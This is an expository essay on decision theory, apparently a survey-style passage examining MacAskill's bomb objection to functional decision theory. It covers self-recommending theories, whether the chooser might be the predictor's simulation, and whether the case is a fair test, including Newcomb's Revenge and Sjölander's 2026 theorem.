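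Schmied answers that hardly anyone has this problem, because nobody has predicted people's earlier selves in enough detail for it to matter. That may be true of actual people, but in the bomb case somebody has made such a prediction. If the prediction came before the commitment, CDT gave the agent no reason to make the commitment cover it. Whether the great commitment is good therefore depends on when the agent makes it and which decision theory she uses to judge it, so it isn't good by definition for every agent.

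### Should a theory recommend itself?

Demski thinks it counts against CDT and EDT that they would often recommend following another theory. If agents could choose which decision procedure to use in later problems, both theories would recommend FDT in many of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, while FDT would recommend itself. Demski calls a theory that passes this test a "consistent fixed-point of normativity", but he is not sure that FDT fully qualifies. On his view, the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, which should lead to the best acts. Distinguishing carefully between these levels only makes the conflict between them easier to see.

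Meacham makes the test more precise, building on work by Brian Skyrms. A theory is self-recommending for an agent if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it rates as best, given her present beliefs and values. No sensible theory will always pass. For example, if someone knows that a coin landed heads but expects to forget it, she should hope that her future self will bet on heads, whatever evidence she has by then. If she expects to start caring only about money, she may not want her future self to pursue it. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs properly, keep the same values and follow the theory.

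Even for these agents, EDT fails in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where it prefers the strategy of taking one box regardless of what the agent sees. CDT fails in Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Whatever else she does, taking one more piece leaves her better off, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. CDT itself would rate the strategy of stopping after 100 pieces much higher.

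A common defence is that such results arise from the agent's inability to bind herself. If Eve could commit to taking finitely many pieces, standard decision theory would let her do so. Meacham shows that both theories would recommend themselves if we considered only agents who can make binding commitments, but he argues that a theory's failures for agents who can't make them can still count against it. He treats the theories' failure to recommend themselves as a prima facie reason to look for an alternative.

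Bentham's Bulldog argues that decision theories are about which choices are rational, and that which dispositions are beneficial is a separate question. If a predictor rewards people for being disposed to act irrationally, CDT can recommend acquiring that disposition without implying that the acts are rational. Bentham's Bulldog complains that FDT's supporters treat these questions as one when they cite the higher earnings of FDT agents. MacAskill adds that the best procedure to follow depends on what the world is like. If long-dead predictors had filled some boxes, he would hope that his child followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know the contents, but CDT if he knew them and she didn't. In everyday life he is glad to follow none of the three, since rules of thumb take far less calculation.

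Gauthier once used a stronger form of Demski's argument. He began with the standard theory of self-interest, argued that by its standards people should believe his own theory instead, and concluded that his own theory was true. Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's reply that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because they conflict, and if it is false, it doesn't matter what people should believe by its standards. The same reply works against anyone who tries to prove FDT by arguing that CDT recommends adopting it.

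Gauthier later argued directly that accepting his theory would be better for us. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes Gauthier's criterion as the view that the correct theory is the one that would best advance the aim of rationality if we obeyed it. Parfit objects that a useful belief can be false. Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and Parfit supposes that this demon rewards the false belief that only people called Bertie who are wearing a pink bow tie can act rationally.

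Demski's argument doesn't depend on inferring truth from usefulness in this way. He can treat self-endorsement as a desirable feature of a theory and count its absence against the theory, as Meacham does. In the bomb case, this is only a limited objection to CDT. Under CDT, the agent should, before the forecast is made, become someone who won't follow CDT on seeing the bomb. Someone who already believes that acts and dispositions are judged by separate standards can accept that without contradiction.

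## What the predictor simulated, and whether you might be the simulation

Comparing policies favours Left only if the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to a bomb, and MacAskill doesn't say that it did. The simulated person in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* might have seen a bomb, an empty box or two closed lids, and might or might not have read a note.

### What did the simulated person see?

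Dai raised this question in a comment under MacAskill's post. Suppose the simulated person saw an empty Left box. She would take it because it was free and harmless, so the predictor would forecast Left and leave the real box empty. If the real agent sees a bomb, the predictor has made its one mistake in a trillion trillion. Her response to the bomb can't have affected the forecast, which concerned her response to an empty box. UDT therefore recommends Right, as CDT and EDT do.

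The policy calculation confirms this. An agent who would take an empty Left box but refuse one with a bomb can expect to lose e × F, or 10⁻²² dollars, while an agent who would take Left in both cases can expect to lose e × V, which is far more.

The result is the same whenever the real agent sees something that the simulated person didn't:

| What the simulated person saw | UDT's advice to an agent who sees a bomb and a note |
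|---|---|
| An empty Left box | Right |
| Two closed boxes | Right |
| A bomb but no note | Right |
| A bomb and the same note | Left |

The third row may look surprising, since whether the agent pays or burns depends on a note. JBlack, a commenter under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, explained it with the calculators that Yudkowsky and Soares use to illustrate subjunctive dependence. Two calculators of the same type can display different answers if people press different buttons. The post's author replied that the dependence holds with or without the note. That is true of an agent whose decision procedure ignores notes, but an FDT agent has no reason to ignore this one. She does best to take Left if she sees a bomb but no note, and Right if she sees both.

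MacAskill's wording suggests that the predictor wrote the note after the simulation, because the note explains what the predictor forecast and where it therefore put the bomb. If so, the simulated person never saw the note, and FDT gives the sensible answer. So defenders of FDT have a fair complaint about the case as published, but critics can answer it by rewriting the case.

### A note that depends on how she reacts to it

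The obvious fix, including the note in the simulation, is circular because the predictor would have to write the note before making the prediction the note reports.

Suppose the predictor always leaves a truthful note and always forecasts what the agent will do after reading it. An agent who does the opposite of whatever the note predicts would make every forecast false, so no predictor could always leave her a truthful note and still be wrong only once in a trillion trillion forecasts. If an agent does whatever the note predicts, either forecast would come true, which is the same problem raised by an agent who takes Left only when it is empty. JBlack noticed the conflict between honesty and accuracy, and added that the agent also needs to know when the predictor leaves a note at all. JBlack had misread the description of the predictor's accuracy and later withdrew the verdicts that accompanied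 the argument, but the conflict doesn't depend on them.

The decision theorist who retold the bomb case as a ransomware attack attributes the problem to the difference between two types of predictor. A "straight" predictor forecasts what will happen and doesn't visibly change the situation in response. The predictor in Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem is straight, because the forecast affects only the contents of a closed box. A "counterfactual" predictor works out what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise, such as seeing a million dollars in a transparent box.

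A straight predictor can't leave an informative note. If the agent will read the note before choosing, the simulation has to include it, so the predictor must settle the wording before running the simulation. But the predictor decides where to put the bomb only afterwards, so the wording can't depend on where the bomb is. A counterfactual predictor can avoid this problem by asking what the agent would do if she read a note announcing a bomb in Left. The predictor leaves both the note and the bomb if she would take Right, and neither if she would take Left. An agent who defies notes no longer causes a paradox, because she counts as someone who would take Left.

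Schmied's version of the case uses a counterfactual predictor, which forecasts how the agent would respond to seeing a bomb. He suggests calling this version Bomb* to avoid confusion. It has no note, and he also leaves out the simulation because he thinks the objection to FDT doesn't depend on how the predictor works.

FDT does recommend Left in Bomb* if the forecast depends on the agent's decision function, so the complaint that MacAskill misdescribed the original case doesn't answer the objection based on the repaired version.

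### Taking Left inside the simulation

But the repair allows another reply. If the predictor made the forecast by simulating the agent in front of a bomb, the simulated agent saw what the real one sees, had the same memories, and reasoned the same way. An agent who sees a bomb therefore can't tell whether she is real or simulated.

If she is the simulated one, taking Left won't burn anybody. It will lead the predictor to leave the real box empty. She would cause this in the ordinary sense, because the predictor decides whether to place the bomb after seeing what she does. So she could have a reason to take Left without accepting anything peculiar to FDT.

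The idea is older than the bomb case. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, cite versions by Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal from 2005 and 2006. The paper begins with Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent might think there is an even chance that she is the predictor's simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she isn't, taking one box costs her $1,000. One-boxing then has a higher expected payoff by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. At these stakes, she should take one box if she thinks the chance that she is the simulation is above about 0.1%.

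This reasoning gives the same advice as FDT, but for a different reason. Cooper and colleagues point out that the agent here can influence the forecast if she is the simulation, or the real choice if she is the real person, but never both. An FDT agent treats her decision as settling both at once.

The reply challenges the premise, which Bentham's Bulldog shares with MacAskill, that the agent is certain what will happen if she takes Left. A simulated person would be just as certain, but she would be wrong to believe that the predictor was long dead, that she was alone in the universe, and that the bomb could kill her. If the agent takes seriously the possibility that she is simulated, she isn't certain which state she is in, so MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs principle doesn't apply to her and she could take Left without violating it.

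### The odds of being the simulation

How likely is it that she is the simulation? One method is to count everyone who could expect to see a bomb. Assume that the predictor runs one faithful simulation, in which the simulated person always sees a bomb, and then acts on the wrong result with probability e. The number of real people who see a bomb depends on what the agent is disposed to do:

| Disposition on seeing a bomb | Simulated people who see a bomb | Expected number of real people who see a bomb | Probability of being the simulation |
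|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 1 | e | 1/(1 + e), or almost 1 |
| Take Right | 1 | 1 − e | 1/(2 − e), or about ½ |

An agent disposed to take Left should therefore be almost certain that she is the simulation. Her chance of being real is about one in a trillion trillion, because a real person with her disposition hardly ever sees a bomb. An agent disposed to take Right should think she is about equally likely to be real or simulated, because the predictor almost always shows the real person a bomb too.

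Philosophers disagree about this method of counting. The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes someone once or twice depending on a coin toss, and she can't remember any earlier waking. Cooper and colleagues construct a version of Newcomb's problem with the same structure. The predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The prediction is right 75% of the time.

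"Thirders" give equal probability to each person the agent might be. There is one such person if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails, so each, including the simulation, gets one third. "Halfers" argue that the agent was going to face the boxes however the coin landed, so seeing them is no evidence about the toss. They give heads a probability of one half and divide the rest equally between the two people on tails, so the simulation gets one quarter.

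This dispute makes almost no difference to the bomb case. By the halfers' method, the probability of being the simulation is 1 − e/2 for someone disposed to take Left and (1 + e)/2 for someone disposed to take Right. Because the error rate e is so small, these are again almost 1 and about one half.

### Why both policies support themselves

Suppose the agent cares about what happens to the real person, whether or not she is that person, and reasons causally. She then asks what her present choice would bring about while holding fixed what her counterpart does. The expected cost to the real person depends on both choices:

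| Simulated person's choice | If the real person would take Left on seeing a bomb | If the real person would take Right on seeing a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Left | eV | eF |
| Right | (1 − e)V | (1 − e)F |

Ideally, the simulated person would take Left and the real person would take Right. The real Left box would then nearly always be empty, and if the predictor made a mistake, the real person would pay only $100. An agent could follow this plan if she could tell whether she was in the simulation, but not otherwise.

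The worst combination is the reverse, in which the simulated person takes Right, the predictor puts a bomb in Left, and the real person takes Left. This matters to an agent disposed to take Left, because she is almost certain that she is the simulation and expects the real person to take Left whatever is in it. If she took Right, she would almost certainly cause the real person's death. If V is $10 million, then averaged over both possibilities, taking Left has an expected cost of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ dollars and taking Right has an expected cost of almost $10 million, so she should take Left.

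An agent who is disposed to take Right reaches the opposite conclusion. If she is the simulation, taking Left would save the real person $100. If she is real, taking Left would kill her. The two possibilities are about equally likely. Taking Left therefore has an expected cost of about $5 million and taking Right about $100, so she should take Right.

So each policy supports itself, because an agent who already expects to follow it has good causal reasons to do so. The simulation reply therefore permits a CDT agent to take Left but doesn't require her to.

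Defenders of FDT usually say that Left is the better policy because it saves $100. The causal reasoner's reason for taking Left is also different from theirs. It is mainly to protect a real person who would otherwise be blown up, and who needs that protection only because she is disposed to take Left.

This doesn't much help an agent who hasn't made up her mind. Suppose she would take Left with probability p, and that she and her counterpart would choose independently. Ignoring the predictor's tiny error rate, Left has the lower expected cost only if p is above (V − 2F)/(2V − 2F), which is almost exactly one half. Her reasoning therefore reinforces whichever choice she already thinks more likely. If p is exactly at the threshold, both boxes have the same expected cost, so she has no reason to stop randomising in that proportion, although doing so would kill the real person about a quarter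 of the time.

### A theorem about the best policy

This example reflects a more general result about decisions under imperfect recall, in which an agent can't tell which of several decision points she has reached. A simulated agent and a real one who see the same thing are in a similar position. According to Cooper and colleagues, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed that if all the dependence in a problem comes from exact copies of the agent, the policy that is best ex ante is always one that a CDT agent could follow, as long as she assigns probabilities as thirders do.

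Jessica Taylor proved a related theorem in 2016, in a post called *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. In these environments, the agent remembers nothing and chooses based only on her current observation. Under SIA, the self-indication assumption, she favours hypotheses on which more observers are in her situation, as thirders do. Taylor showed that every policy that is optimal by UDT's standard supports itself under CDT and SIA, but that some policies that support themselves in this way are not optimal.

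The bomb case fits both halves of the theorem. Taking Left is the best policy ex ante, so the theorem implies that it supports itself. Taking Right also supports itself, although it is worse ex ante.

A case without predictors shows how an agent can get stuck with the worse policy. A driver will pass two identical junctions and won't remember whether she has already passed one. She gets 1 if she turns off at the first, 0 if she turns off at the second, and 2 if she drives past both, so she should never turn off. But if she expects to turn off at every junction, she will conclude that she is at the first, since she would never reach the second. If she drove on this once, she would turn off at the second and get 0, so turning off now looks better.

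UDT avoids this problem because it evaluates the response at both junctions together, just as it does with the simulated and real responses to the bomb. A CDT agent who is unsure where she is, or who she is, changes only one response at a time. The simulation reply can therefore reconcile taking Left with CDT, but it doesn't explain why an agent should choose Left over Right. To justify that choice, defenders still need to argue that she should follow the policy that was best before the prediction.

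### Caring only about oneself

So far the agent has cared about the real person even if she herself is only a simulation. Dai considers an indexically selfish agent, who cares about whichever individual she happens to be and not about copies or simulations of herself.

Such an agent could reason that if she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter to her, because the simulation will end as soon as she has chosen. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. She would therefore prefer Right even if she were almost certain that she was the simulation.

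Dai thinks this version of the bomb objection works, at least against applying UDT to humans. UDT evaluates whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which of the people in it is "me". An indexically selfish agent needs that information to express what she wants. UDT therefore forces her to care about her copies, and can't give what Dai considers the intuitively correct answer for someone with her values. Dai sees no similar problem for an AI, because building a selfish one makes little sense.

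One commenter suggested that in simple worlds like this one, an indexically selfish agent would want to commit to UDT with a different utility function that adds up how well things go for each person she might be. The simulated person's prospects are the same whichever box she takes, so only the real person's prospects affect which policy has the higher total, and taking Left is again the best policy. But this argument, like the point about binding commitments that Dai had already conceded, shows only what she would choose before knowing anything about her situation.

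People may not be selfish in this way. The simulated person remembers the real person's life and has the same plans. If she learned she was about to disappear, she might still want those plans to succeed, much as people care about what happens after they die. But a decision theory that works only for people with such concerns is less general than FDT is supposed to be, and MacAskill can stipulate that the agent doesn't have them.

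### Predictors that simulate nobody

The reply also assumes that the agent could be the simulation. If the simulation has no experiences, a conscious agent can infer that she is real. Defenders sometimes answer that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious, but this claim is controversial, and the bomb case does not support it.

An agent who infers from her own consciousness that she is real, and takes Right for that reason, still pays the fee, even if her inference is sound. An accurate model of her will produce the same answer whether or not it is conscious, so the predictor will forecast Right and put a bomb in Left.

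The predictor might not have run a simulation. MacAskill notes elsewhere in his critique that someone could predict a choice in Newcomb's problem from the agent's past behaviour, or by painting a box in a colour she finds hard to resist. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that a predictor would run an exact simulation of anyone's mind, however accurate its predictions were. These points apply more directly to Bomb*, where Schmied leaves the method open, than to MacAskill's original case, where he specifies a simulation.

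A doubt about the method makes surprisingly little difference to a Left-taker. Suppose she thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor created a conscious simulation. On average, 10⁻⁶ simulated people and 10⁻²⁴ real people with her disposition see a bomb. On seeing one, she should still be almost certain that she is simulated, and taking Left still supports itself. (The same arithmetic favours any other explanation that was likelier beforehand than a prediction error, including that the set-up isn't as described.)

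For anyone less committed, though, the doubt raises the tipping point between the two policies from about one half to about 99.9999%. Unless she was already that sure she would take Left, the chance that she is real is high enough for her to take Right.

Cooper and colleagues try to extend the reply to predictors that don't simulate anyone. They suggest that whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. An agent who believes that a forecast will match her action exactly should perhaps treat the forecast as an exact copy of herself, and consider that she might be an entity in the predictor's mind.

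They also show that many kinds of dependence can be represented as if they came from simulations. In the bomb case, if the agent would take Left with probability p, the predictor forecasts Left with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. It would forecast Left with the same probability if it simulated her with probability 1 − 2e and otherwise tossed a fair coin. In one of their harder examples, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with a twin whose behaviour follows hers in a more complicated way. She can model the twin as running three simulations of her and usually doing what the majority do. The twin chooses twice, which makes six simulations in all, so Dorothea gives herself a one-in-seven chance of being the real Dorothea and a six-in-seven chance of being a simulation.

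The method requires that a small change in the agent's policy never cause a sudden jump in what depends on it. In some problems with such jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT agree with the best ex ante policy. The more serious difficulty for the bomb case is that a model can be useful without being true. It may be possible to describe the predictor as if it ran a simulation, but a person looking at the bomb could reasonably doubt that she is part of its calculations.

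MacAskill could stipulate that the agent knows she is real, but whether the objection survives depends on how she knows. If she can see something that the simulated person couldn't, such as a mark on the wall, her situation differs from the one the predictor examined. UDT then recommends taking Right if she sees the mark and Left if she doesn't, so the objection disappears. If she knows because the predictor worked out her response without creating anyone who could wonder whether they were real, the objection survives, because FDT still recommends Left and she has no reason to think she might be simulated. Critics should therefore use this second version of the case.

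### Could she be merely hypothetical?

Some defenders of FDT respond even to that version by suggesting that the agent might be neither real nor simulated, but a hypothetical person the predictor is considering.

In 2019, a LessWrong user called dxu argued that the description of Schwarz's blackmail case never establishes whether the person facing the blackmailer is the real victim or a hypothetical version of her. A reader quoted the argument to Schwarz in the comments on his blog in May 2020. According to dxu, her own decision settles the matter. If she pays, she is almost certainly real, but if she refuses, she is very likely a counterfactual person in a situation that hardly ever occurs. On this view, an agent who takes Left in the bomb case very probably makes herself hypothetical, in which case no one actually burns.

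Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he saw what dxu probably meant, but he didn't think it was relevant to rational choice and found no argument in the comment that it was.

A discussion under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* gives a more careful version of the idea. Suppose a computer program assigns a response to every possible observation, including a green sky. That response is fixed even if the sky never turns green, and someone might be able to prove what it is without running the program on that input. Similarly, there can be a fact about how an agent would respond to a bomb even if nobody like her ever sees one, and a predictor can use that fact. Another commenter compared this to showing a game-playing program a false record of earlier rounds, full of moves it would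 never have made. The program will respond to the record even though those rounds never took place.

The critic in that discussion objected that a function returns nothing if nobody ever runs it. This is too strong, since a program can have a definite response to an input it never receives. The same critic's other objection, that whatever happens to an agent is real by definition, is harder to answer. If the predictor only proves something about the agent's response, nobody sees a bomb or wonders whether she is hypothetical, so anyone who does must be either a real person or a simulated one.

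The green-sky example shows how a forecast can depend on a response that never occurs, but it gives an agent looking at a bomb no reason to doubt that she exists. If she knows that the predictor simulated nobody, she can conclude that she is real and that the predictor either correctly forecast that she would take Right or made a mistake about her.

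## Is the bomb case a fair test?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem, and they say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it does worse. The bomb case looks like such a problem, since the FDT agent burns while anyone who follows CDT or EDT pays $100 and leaves unharmed. But it counts against their claim only if it is fair.

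Fairness matters less to MacAskill's other use of the case. If taking Left is plainly a mistake, FDT gives bad advice, regardless of how the predictor treats people. A defender of FDT who showed that the case was unfair would still have to explain why the agent should take Left and burn.

### Rewarding an act and rewarding a method

The dispute about fairness began with Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers say that the predictor rewards irrationality, and it is easy to invent a problem that does. Yudkowsky and Soares describe "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The rule does badly in most situations, but it does very well if a reliable predictor rewards the agents who follow it and punishes everyone else. Nobody would adopt the rule for that reason, and two-boxers think the wealth of one-boxers is equally poor evidence that one-boxing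 is rational.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabet predictor, unlike Newcomb's, pays people according to how they decide rather than what they choose. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer gets the million whether she follows EDT, follows FDT or just dislikes transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem.

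FDT's defenders accept that it can lose in other problems. A mind reader might give $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT, or to anyone who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone could design a problem like this against any theory, so they don't think such a loss shows which theory is better for making decisions.

Yudkowsky and Soares also admit in a footnote that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, because she and the copy choose alike, while a CDT or EDT agent might escape. The game fits the literal definition of fairness, since it punishes one particular act whoever performs it, but it is obviously rigged against the FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with a CDT agent's result in a game against a copy of the CDT agent, but they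 know of no general way to convert one such game into another.

### The bomb depends on what she would do

In the bomb case, an agent who always picks the option that comes first alphabetically does exactly as well as an FDT agent. She would take Left even on seeing a bomb there, so the predictor almost always leaves the Left box empty. The predictor would treat her the same way if she took Left out of loyalty to her past self. People who would take Right almost always find a bomb, whether they follow CDT, EDT or common sense. The predictor also simulates whoever is going to choose, rather than a fixed copy of an FDT agent. The case therefore passes the test for fairness.

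For this to be right, an agent's "behaviour" has to include what she would do in situations that may never arise. Someone who would take Left despite a bomb hardly ever sees one, so she hardly ever makes the choice that keeps her box empty. Schwarz quotes a wording of the definition that covers "actual and counterfactual behavior". Defenders of FDT need this broader wording, because without it the transparent version of Newcomb's problem would be unfair too.

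They also can't complain that the agent knows the forecast, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't require ignorance of it, and their own examples include agents who can see what the predictor has done. *When to take one box, when to take two* sets stricter conditions, under which the bomb case isn't a Newcomb problem. Participants must not know the forecast, and they must think it equally likely to be correct whichever act they consider. Someone looking at the bomb knows that the forecast was Right, so it is correct if she takes Right and wrong if she takes Left.

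Anyone who still finds the case unfair must have a different complaint. In the comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, one reader objects to the extreme stakes, and Vaniver objects that MacAskill considers only the one failure in a trillion trillion and ignores all the times FDT saves the agent $100. Vaniver's objection is about how to compare agents' results. Suppose two agents would both take Left if it were empty, but only one of them would take Right on seeing a bomb. That agent does at least as well as the other whether or not there is a bomb, but she does worse on average because she nearly always faces one.

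Schwarz accepts that averages of this kind often favour FDT among purely selfish agents. But he told a commenter in January 2019 that he would rather ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. CDT generally wins by that test, though he says he can't prove that his test is the better one.

The definition of fairness doesn't specify when a problem begins, so it can't determine whether FDT wins or loses the bomb case. If the problem begins when the agent sees the bomb, it is fair because the outcome depends only on which box she takes, and FDT loses. The problem is also fair if it begins before the forecast, but then FDT wins.

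### A father who followed FDT

Schwarz thinks FDT also does worse than CDT in another case, Procreation. A woman is deciding whether to have children. She knows that having them would make her miserable, but she would rather live miserably than never have existed. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, she might well never have been born, so FDT tells her to have children. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and has a much better life.

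One commenter thinks the story contradicts itself because the father's existence didn't depend on his choice in the way his daughter's does, so FDT would have told him not to have children. Schwarz answers that the daughter needs only a reason to believe that her father faced the same choice. But if that belief is mistaken, the problem violates the requirement that the agent's beliefs be accurate.

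omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, discusses another reply. (omnizoid is the name that the writer of Bentham's Bulldog uses on LessWrong.) Heighn, who defends FDT, says that Procreation punishes people for following FDT, whatever they decide. omnizoid answers that they could do better by following CDT. Heighn objects that this wasn't an option, since the woman was choosing only whether to have children. omnizoid replies that people who take CDT's advice are still happier.

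Heighn is right that the case is unfair by the definition. Suppose two daughters would both stay childless, one because CDT recommends it and the other because FDT does. The father's choice would match the FDT daughter's, so she would probably never have been born, while the CDT daughter's reasoning has no such connection with his. The daughters would do the same thing but fare differently because of how they decide. The father plays the same role as the copy in the rigged game.

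Defenders of FDT suggest a fairer version, in which the father followed the same theory as his daughter. Daughters who follow FDT are then born and live miserably, while those who follow CDT are unlikely to be born. The bomb case doesn't need this change, because the predictor already models how each agent decides.

omnizoid also makes a broader point. If gangs beat up everyone who followed FDT, FDT agents would be worse off, but this wouldn't show that their theory was wrong. Defenders of FDT agree, so they accept that an agent can choose rationally and still do worse than others. Two-boxers say the same about themselves in Newcomb's problem. A commenter replies that the gangs care which theory people follow, while Newcomb's predictor cares only which boxes they take. The commenter traces this distinction to an earlier paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, which calls such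 problems "decision-determined".

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* presents a simpler case against the claim that FDT agents generally do better. In Newcomb's Revenge, the agent can again take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A demon has worked out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It has left the opaque box empty if she would take one box there, and put $1,000,000 inside if she would take two.

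Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including FDT agents. If the predictions in both problems are correct, the winnings are:

| Choice in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's Revenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |

A two-boxer who faces each problem once therefore ends up $1,000 richer than a one-boxer who does the same. Schwarz sees no reason to think either problem is more far-fetched than the other, so he thinks we can't say which disposition is better without knowing more about the world.

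Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness excludes Newcomb's Revenge, because the demon pays people for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz doesn't see why this makes the case less fair, since in both problems a demon favours people with a particular disposition.

However, a theory can win its followers the million in Newcomb's problem by giving them the right advice about that problem, while no advice about Newcomb's Revenge can do this. FDT also doesn't always recommend one-boxing. If an FDT agent knew that she would face both problems, and that the demon's payment would depend on what she did in the first, she would take this into account and choose two boxes, for a total of $1,002,000. She does worse only when she doesn't know that someone will reward two-boxing later.

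This is a good reason to exclude Newcomb's Revenge from a test of a theory's advice. But it doesn't show that FDT agents do better in life, because that depends on how often people meet each kind of problem. In April 2023 a commenter told Schwarz that people constantly decide whether to trust one another based on character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that real people also care about morality, integrity and their reputations. He suspected that the case for FDT depends on assuming that people want only simple things such as money.

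### Who is begging the question?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares measure success in several ways. He finds passages in their paper about what agents earn over their lives, what they would earn on average if they faced a problem repeatedly, and how they would do in other possible worlds. He also thinks it is a weak argument to say that FDT does best in fair problems without defining "fair" or explaining why that class of problems matters.

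A definition wouldn't satisfy him either. Supporters of CDT believe two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem. The theories disagree about how to calculate expected utility, so he thinks it is circular to use one theory's calculation to show that it is better than the others.

Yudkowsky and Soares similarly accuse two-boxers of begging the question when they dismiss FDT's success by claiming that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, since FDT's rationality is what is in dispute. They say critics would need independent evidence that FDT gives bad advice, as there is for alphabetical decision theory. MacAskill could offer the bomb case as such evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves consider the worry that, if FDT's advice is odd enough, FDT may fail some fair test that nobody has thought of yet.

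Schwarz finds another ambiguity in the phrase "depends only on the agent's behaviour". If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT, and EDT's supporters will say this is the right standard. If it means subjunctive dependence, CDT's supporters will object that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz concludes that FDT does better than its rivals only on a peculiar reading tailored to FDT.

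The CDT supporters' objection needs some refinement, because a choice can be fair even if its outcome depends on something nobody can control. Whether an umbrella is useful, for example, depends on the weather. But the weather is the same for everyone, whereas Newcomb's predictor gives one-boxers a full box and two-boxers an empty one. Two-boxers regard this as a difference in the agents' circumstances, while FDT's supporters regard it as a result of what the agents decide. Both sides accept that one-boxers usually leave richer, so MacAskill's charge of circularity applies only to the inference that one-boxing is therefore the better choice.

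### Representing fair problems as games

A commenter on Schwarz's post compared thought experiments to the small automatic tests that programmers run on their code. On this view, a decision problem should be a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a decision theory passes if it supplies the strategy with the highest score. Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as passing. In his view, FDT fails every test in the post.

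Demski proposes a more precise version of the same idea. He thinks the FDT paper should have included a simple setting where fairness is rigorously defined, and he suggests the one-player games that cousin_it used as a model of UDT. Such a game can't represent the player's reasons for a move, so it can't include a demon who pays people for following EDT. Demski concludes that these games can't represent any unfair problem.

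They can represent the bomb case. The player first chooses a box in the simulation, where she sees a bomb. The predictor then acts on her choice, or on the opposite one with probability e. If this puts a bomb in the real Left box, she chooses again. She doesn't know whether this is her first choice or her second, so her strategy must prescribe the same box both times. The expected payoffs are the same as in Schmied's version of the case, so Left is again the better strategy unless V is enormous.

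Newcomb's Revenge also fits this setting if the player's first move is her choice in the Newcomb problem that the demon examines. Her best strategy is then to take two boxes in both problems. Procreation doesn't fit, because the father's choice would have to be the daughter's own move if she followed FDT and a chance event if she followed CDT.

Demski's proposal gives a clear class of problems in which UDT always does best, as does FDT when it recommends the same acts. This is true by definition, because Demski measures success by expected payoff under the prior, which is what UDT maximises. A causal decision theorist could instead treat the forecast as a chance event whose probability doesn't depend on the player's strategy. In that game, Right is the better response to a bomb, because the player would face one equally often whatever her strategy.

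### A theorem about the best decision theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, measures success without relying on any one theory's calculation of expected utility. The paper imagines a policy-maker who can get a whole population to follow a decision theory d, perhaps through education. Its measure, E(U(d)), is the average utility that people would then have. Sjölander makes two main assumptions:

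- **Correct models.** People's beliefs are accurate wherever their theory relies on them.
- **No direct effect.** A theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose. In symbols, U(a, d) = U(a) for every act a and theory d.

Under these assumptions, Sjölander proves that no theory does better than "personal decision theory", on which each agent should maximise her own expected utility. The proof is that if a theory matters only through the acts it produces, none can beat one that gives each person her best act. Sjölander's version of CDT instead recommends the act that would be best on average if everyone did it. Suppose smoking is better for 70% of people and abstaining is better for the rest. This version of CDT recommends smoking to everyone, which is wrong for 30% of them, while personal decision theory recommends the better act to each person.

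The second assumption resembles a definition of fairness, but it is much stricter than the one Yudkowsky and Soares use. It fails in Newcomb's problem if a person's theory influences the forecast, because the theory then affects her winnings through the contents of the box as well as through her choice. Sjölander therefore says that the theorem doesn't apply there, and compares the theories directly. With the usual prizes, CDT has the higher average only if the predictor is less than 0.1 percentage points more likely to forecast two-boxing when people follow CDT than when they follow EDT. This threshold is the small prize divided by the large one.

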